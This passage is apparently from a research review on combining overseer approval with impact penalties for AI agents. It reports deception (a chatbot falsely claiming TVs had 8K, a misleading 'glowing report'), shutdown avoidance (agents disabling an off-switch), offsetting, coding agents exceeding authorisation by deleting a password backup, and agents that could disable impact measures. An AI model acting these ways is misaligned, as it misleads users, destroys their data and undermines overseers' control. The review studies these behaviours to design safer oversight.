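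### The case for waiting

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that overseers should see results before they rate. Their name for the method stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A person who rates a chatbot's advice straight after a conversation has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Liang and colleagues compare two ways of valuing advice:

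- Foresight value: the user's expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation.
- Hindsight value: the user's expected benefit, according to a model of the world that hasn't seen the conversation.

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic. It can't raise the hindsight value this way, because its words don't change how the model simulates the world and affect the result only through what the user decides to do. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't gain by saying things to the user that make them worse.

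In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who were choosing between three products. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A customer who bought nothing got a benefit of 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product got −1. For a suitable product, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Buying a suitable product for $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 would score 0.8.

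A large language model played the customer and simulated what happened after the purchase. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, its satisfaction scores rose while the customers' real benefit fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

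Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so their first ratings could hardly have taught a chatbot to be honest. Their later ratings clearly favoured the honest chatbot. This is strong evidence for rating in hindsight in a task where the result is easy to check. However, the ratings used in training came from a language model, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer, multi-stage tasks may need more elaborate simulation.

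*Future-as-Label* (2026) supports the same side with an argument about forecasting. A language model judging a forecast has only the information the forecaster had, so it may pass on its own biases. The event provides new evidence. Because the method trains on past events, with the outcomes hidden from the forecaster, the forecaster can't improve its score by changing them.

### When results can be trusted

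The hindsight results are consistent with the loan experiment because the agents could influence the outcome in different ways. Liang and colleagues' chatbot could change which television the customer bought but not whether it had 8K resolution, so checking the resolution exposed the lie. In the loan task, the agent's summary influenced the decision that produced its score, and the score rewarded the wrong thing.

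Misleading a customer in one answer is a single-step hack, which MONA was not meant to stop. Waiting for the result before judging the answer helps against such hacks because the result can expose the lie. But in a multi-step hack, the first step changes how good the result will look. If an overseer in the test-writing task waited to see how the program did on those tests, trivial tests would appear to have led to a perfect program. The overseer would then have a reason to approve of trivial tests, and training would reinforce them as ordinary reinforcement learning did.

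Farquhar and colleagues reply to Liang and colleagues that, for future superhuman systems, rating actions in advance and dealing with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools, would be safer. This is reasonable for an agent that can tamper with its results unnoticed. It is less convincing for a shopping assistant, because the overseer can check the result independently and a rating given in advance rewards lying.

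An overseer can also see part of the result before giving approval. In the discussion below the post introducing MONA, Shah considered an agent that books a restaurant table on a computer. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". Shah expected the overseer to notice the mistake at the next step and approve of going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He would also let the overseer see the screen that appears after each click, which would prevent many such mistakes. This gives the agent a reason to make the next screen look good, but it has much less room to do so with one click than with a whole day's work.

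## What happens when an impact penalty is added to approval?

An overseer who rates a plan in advance may not foresee all its effects, and one who waits for the result may check only what they asked for. An impact penalty lowers an action's score according to how much the action changes the world or the agent's options, whether or not the overseer notices. Researchers developed such penalties for agents that maximise a written reward. In the disk example, a penalty makes the agent less likely to delete files because of a lucky rating, but it doesn't help with the glowing report.

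### Why incomplete objectives call for limited impact

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so the machine can keep improving the ones in its objective only by taking resources from the others.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose each value starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 for each and zero for the other two, which lowers the total to 14.1.

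Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. They assume that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. Under that assumption, enough optimisation of an incomplete objective will push the person's well-being below any given level, provided that the omitted features can fall far enough. If the machine instead keeps every omitted feature at its starting value, any gain in its objective is also a gain for the person. They accept that this is hard to do, because the omitted features are probably numerous and unknown. An impact penalty is a rough substitute that discourages change in general.

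Overseers can weigh only the effects they know about, so their approval doesn't cover everything it is supposed to. The effects they miss are like features missing from the machine's objective.

### Two ways to measure impact

An impact penalty compares the state after the agent acts with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder it has become to reach other states. They define the reachability R(s; x) as 1 if the agent is already in state x, and multiply it by a discount factor for each step the agent needs to get there from s. If s is the current state and s′ is the baseline, the impact is

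d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all N possible states x. The agent's score is its reward minus a constant times d.

Suppose a disk has ten possible states, and the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing. After archiving some files, it can still restore them, so the impact is 0 without discounting. If it deletes them, it can no longer reach the four states that contain those files, so the impact is 4/10 = 0.4. With discounting, archiving also has some impact, because restoring the files takes extra steps.

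Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on a grid where an agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. Agents took this route if they had no penalty, or a simpler one that depended only on whether they could return to the baseline state. Pushing the box in either direction made an exact return impossible, so both routes had the same simple penalty. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route, because a box in the corner puts more states out of reach.

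Modern models still fail the same test. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of it without telling them the goal. Each model's hidden safety score averaged 6 to 10 points lower than the reward it could see, out of a maximum of about 45.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. If ∅ means doing nothing, then

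penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the main reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two extra goals, for which the agent could collect 10 and 6 if it did nothing. An action that changes these amounts to 4 and 8 has a penalty of 6 + 2 = 8. Dividing by 16 gives 0.5, so with λ = 0.67 the action loses about 0.34 points.

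The extra goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated 30 at random, and an agent that planned with a perfect model of its surroundings passed all five of their gridworld tests, including the one with the box. An ordinary learning agent failed three. But when λ was above 1, an agent that learned by trial and error never finished its task, because finishing scored 1 − λ, which is negative. The penalty was that large because reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the extra goals.

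### Perverse incentives and the choice of baseline

A poorly chosen baseline can give the agent new reasons to misbehave. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi makes the starting state impossible to restore, so agents that used this baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. This behavior is called interference. On a computer, such an agent might stop users from deleting their own files.

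Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, the intact vase counted as impact at every later step. With most of the penalties tested, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

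Turner and colleagues respond by comparing each action with doing nothing on that step alone. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the intact vase is part of the next baseline, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. Krakovna and colleagues found that this stepwise baseline prevented both interference and offsetting in their tests. However, it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the end of that step, and when it breaks on a later step, it would also have broken if the agent had done nothing on that step. Both teams therefore compare what would happen later if the agent took the action with what would happen if it didn't, assuming that it does nothing more in either case.

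"Doing nothing" can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. The agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing along the road would be a better baseline, but it applies only to driving. For an assistant, the baseline might be to hand the decision to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a similar reference point, Kosoy's proposed agent that always delegates to a human, but uses it to judge performance rather than impact.

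Designers must also decide whether gaining abilities counts as impact. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because of cases where doing nothing would let people switch the agent off. An agent that disables the switch can do more than it could have done after a shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from doing so. In their tests, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages the agent from making useful changes.

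Approval might reduce offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work to lower the impact penalty. In the vase test, the agent was rewarded only for rescuing the vase, whereas an overseer would also judge what it did next. Suppose an agent has archived the files, and the baseline is that it never acted. The user rates leaving the archive alone 3 and undoing the work 0. If the archive counts as 1 unit of impact, the agent undoes its work only when λ, the weight on the penalty, is above 3. Approval can discourage offsetting in this way only if the user understands what the agent is doing.

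### The combined score

No published method seems to set the weights for combining approval with a general impact penalty, so the numbers here come from the invented disk example. The simplest combination is

score = rating − λ × impact.

With the average ratings and impacts given earlier, the scores are:

| λ | ASK | ARCHIVE | DELETE | GLOWING REPORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
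| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −12 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | −20 | 1 |

The penalty gives some protection against noise, because it makes DELETE much less likely to outscore ARCHIVE on a single lucky rating. But it also makes ASK more likely to outscore ARCHIVE. The last column gives the average true value of the agent's choice when the glowing report isn't available:

| λ | DELETE outscores ARCHIVE | ASK outscores ARCHIVE | Average true value |
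|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 0.4% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 4.4 |
| 3 | less than 0.1% | 50% | 3.5 |

A small penalty helps a little, but a large one does more harm than good. The user loses only 1 point when the agent chooses DELETE instead of ARCHIVE, but 3 when it chooses ASK. The best λ depends on these numbers. If deletion were disastrous, for example, a larger penalty would be worthwhile.

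The protection also depends on the action with the noisiest ratings happening to have the most impact. A penalty can't correct a rating that is too high by chance if the action changes very little.

A wider search needs a larger penalty. With 20 ways to delete the files, as in the earlier example, at least one of them outscores ARCHIVE about 80% of the time at λ = 1 and 22% at λ = 2. The designer can't keep raising λ, because above λ = 3 ASK scores higher than ARCHIVE on average. Estimates of impact will have errors too, and λ multiplies them. If the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a single way of deleting the files outscores ARCHIVE at λ = 2 rises from 1% to about 5%.

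The penalty can therefore rule out actions that approval alone would allow. Above λ = 3, it excludes archiving, which the user understands and likes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar trade-off when developers keep a model close to its original behaviour. Doing so lowers the risk from a badly chosen objective but also limits how useful the model can be.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also describes the KL penalty used in training language models. This penalty resembles the impact penalty in the combined score, but it measures how much training has changed the model rather than the model's effect on the world. A model that was already inclined to delete files before training could therefore keep deleting them without any penalty.

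### Why the glowing report survives

The glowing report and honest archiving (ARCHIVE) each have an impact of 1, so a penalty lowers both scores equally and the report stays 2 points ahead at every λ. ASK beats the report only when λ is above 5, and by then it already beats ARCHIVE, so no value of λ leads the agent to archive the files properly. The report might even change the disk less than honest archiving, because the agent moves only a few files. Raising λ would then increase the report's lead.

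An obvious repair is to count changes in the overseer's beliefs as impact, since the report works by changing what the user believes. The difficulty is that honest reports change beliefs too. Suppose the designer subtracts μ points for each unit of change in the user's beliefs, and the agent has three options:

| Option | Rating | Change in beliefs | Score at μ = 0.5 | Score at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
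| Archive and report honestly | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Archive and say nothing | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Glowing report | 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 4 |

The agent never reports honestly. It sends the glowing report when μ is below about 0.83 and sends nothing when μ is higher. The impact penalty might work even worse for an agent that finds signs of a failing disk, because a useful warning would change the user's beliefs a great deal. Asking for permission also gives the user information, so ASK would no longer avoid the penalty.

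Penalising only false beliefs would avoid this, but the designer would need some way to tell which beliefs are false. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes truthfulness a separate part of the score. Nayebi's theoretical assistant has five objectives, weighted so that the safety objectives take priority over the task:

1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
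3. Tell the truth.
4. Limit impact.
5. Do the task well.

Truthfulness scores +1 if every sentence the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise. No gain from the task or from lower impact can make up for a false sentence. The impact term uses a version of attainable utility based on the assistant's own beliefs about the world, not the human's, so informing someone doesn't in itself count as impact.

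This would rule out a report that falsely claims to have archived everything. It might not rule out one that describes a few archived files in glowing but accurate terms. An assistant that says nothing would also get a perfect score for truthfulness. Nayebi proves that if the assistant learns each objective with only a small error, the chance of a safety failure is also small. But if the assistant learned what counts as true from a user who believes the glowing report, the error might not be small.

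### Counting the same side effect twice

A careful overseer already gives lower ratings to actions with bad side effects. Suppose the user thinks deleting the files would be worth 8 without side effects and takes off 1 point for each of its 4 units of impact, which gives the rating of 4. Archiving is worth 6 before the user takes off 1 for its impact. An impact penalty with λ = 1 deducts these points again, so each unit of impact lowers the agent's score by 2 points instead of 1. If the user has judged the side effects correctly, the only benefit of the second deduction is its modest protection against noise.

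One solution is to ask the overseer to rate only how well an action does the task, and leave side effects to the penalty. But this would waste the overseer's knowledge of which side effects matter. A general impact measure may treat losing a temporary file and losing a family photograph as equally serious.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) give a robot a separate reward for its task, and the robot learns only the penalty for side effects from human feedback, which can include approval or disapproval of single actions. In one simulated task, the robot crosses a room without knowing that it shouldn't break vases. People can tell it that breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. Human judgement therefore affects only the penalty, where it can separate serious side effects from trivial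 ones. But Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the feedback is accurate, so their results don't show what would happen with an overseer who misses side effects.

Another option is to penalize the agent only for effects the overseer didn't expect. The overseer would estimate an action's impact while rating it, and the agent would lose points only if a separate forecast was higher. If the overseer expected deletion to have an impact of 1 and the forecast was 4, the penalty would be 3λ. This would largely avoid double counting, but nobody seems to have tested it.

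### Side effects the overseer misses

A separate impact penalty would add little if overseers knew about every side effect, but evidence from coding agents suggests that they often won't. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 150 harmless-looking tasks, each with one program to check the result and another to check for a particular kind of damage. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage.

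In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another, without adding them again if it runs twice. One agent met this requirement by emptying the first file. A user who checks the combined file will find it correct, and may not look at the emptied file until much later.

These figures show that stronger models make many of the same mistakes as a weaker model, and that checking the requested result can miss them. They don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues built the benchmark by adjusting tasks until the weaker model completed them while causing damage, and then kept the best examples.

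An impact penalty seems most useful when actions with different impacts would get the same rating, as when the user would rate a script that empties the first file the same as one that leaves it alone. Without noise, even a tiny λ makes the agent choose the second script, and a λ that small rarely excludes anything useful. In the glowing report example, by contrast, the ratings differ but the impacts are the same.

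*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task very close to the disk example. The user asks the agent to quickly tidy up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only backup of important passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup.

Across 500 such scenarios, the product that tends to ask before continuing exceeded the user's authorisation in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the underlying model, while the other three did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. Clear instructions also helped. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt listed what it was allowed to do, but did so 17.1% of the time when the list was missing. Asking first and stating limits may therefore prevent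 many side effects without a general measure of impact, at least when the user can say in advance what is off limits.

### When the penalty looks ahead

An impact penalty summed over later steps would bring back the long-term planning that one-step approval removes, even if the agent still counted approval for only the current step.

Suppose a disk needs clearing every week for five weeks. Archiving by hand has a rating of 5 and an impact of 1 each time. In the first week, the agent could instead install a script that clears the disk automatically, which the user rates 4 and which has a measured impact of 2. After that, the agent has nothing to do, and the script's work counts as part of the baseline. With λ = 1, the choice in the first week depends on which penalties count:

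| What the agent maximises | Archive by hand | Install the script |
|---|---|---|
| This week's rating minus this week's penalty | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| This week's rating minus all five weeks' penalties | 5 − 5 = 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

The far-sighted penalty gives the agent a reason to hand its work to an unsupervised program. It could also give the agent a reason to disable whatever measures its impact, since this would lower every later penalty. In the causal influence diagram, there is now a path from the action through later states and later penalties to the score, so Theorem 3.1 no longer rules out an incentive to control those states.

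Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. both trained their agents to maximise the penalised reward over a whole episode, so copying their training methods would have this effect. The designer can avoid this by counting only the penalty for the current action. That penalty can still include delayed effects if they are forecast, rather than measured from what the agent later appears to have changed. MONA puts the same condition on approval.

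A one-step penalty does not limit the total impact of many steps. With λ = 1, an agent will take a step that the overseer rates 0.1 points above stopping and that has an impact of 0.05. A hundred such steps have a combined impact of 5, more than that of deleting the files in the original example, even though each step seemed acceptable on its own.

### The closest experiments

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that combining a side-effect penalty with human oversight could reduce the amount of human input an agent needs. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on human approval minus a general impact penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents when evaluating finished models.

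Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closest to the combined score. Their agent chooses the action a that maximises

U(s, a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own score for the action, each qᵢ is a score from a different overseer, and a₀ is a safe fallback. In the experiments, weaker language models acted as the overseers. The overseers don't have to agree about what is best, because any large difference from their scores for the fallback counts against an action.

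Overman and Bayati prove that above some threshold value of λ, the agent always chooses the fallback. The threshold is the largest value, across all actions, of an action's advantage over the fallback divided by its impact. With ASK as the fallback in the disk example, these values are (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 for DELETE, (5 − 2)/1 = 3 for ARCHIVE and (7 − 2)/1 = 5 for the glowing report, so the threshold is 5. They also show that preventing a harmful action may take a very large λ if the overseers can barely tell it from the fallback. If the glowing report had an impact of only 0.1, the threshold would be 50.

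Instead of fixing λ, their method raises it after harm and lowers it after safe steps, to keep the rate of harm close to a chosen target. They tested this on text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Method | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
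| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

A moderate penalty greatly reduced violations with no apparent downside. A strict penalty removed most of the extra reward the agent could earn compared with always choosing the safe option. In a coding test with a deliberately untrustworthy agent, the method also kept harm close to the target level, but the agent solved fewer problems.

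This is encouraging evidence for the general idea, but the main score came from a language model rather than human approval, and the penalty only filtered the choices of a model that was already trained. The method also depends on detecting whether each action did harm. If nobody notices that a glowing report is misleading, the report counts as a safe step and λ goes down.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models with a penalty, but used outcome reward instead of approval. Their program subtracts points whenever the agent takes an action on a forbidden list, such as running a destructive command. On a set of computer terminal tasks, a small model trained this way committed 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for one trained on outcomes alone. Both models rarely solved the tasks (10% and 12%), but the one trained with the penalty took about three times as many productive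 actions, so it hadn't simply become passive.

When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every training run, because the surest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing. They call this the inaction trap. In a system that combines approval with an impact penalty, approval would have to give the agent its reason to act, which would work only if overseers rated useful work far enough above asking a harmless question to outweigh the penalty.
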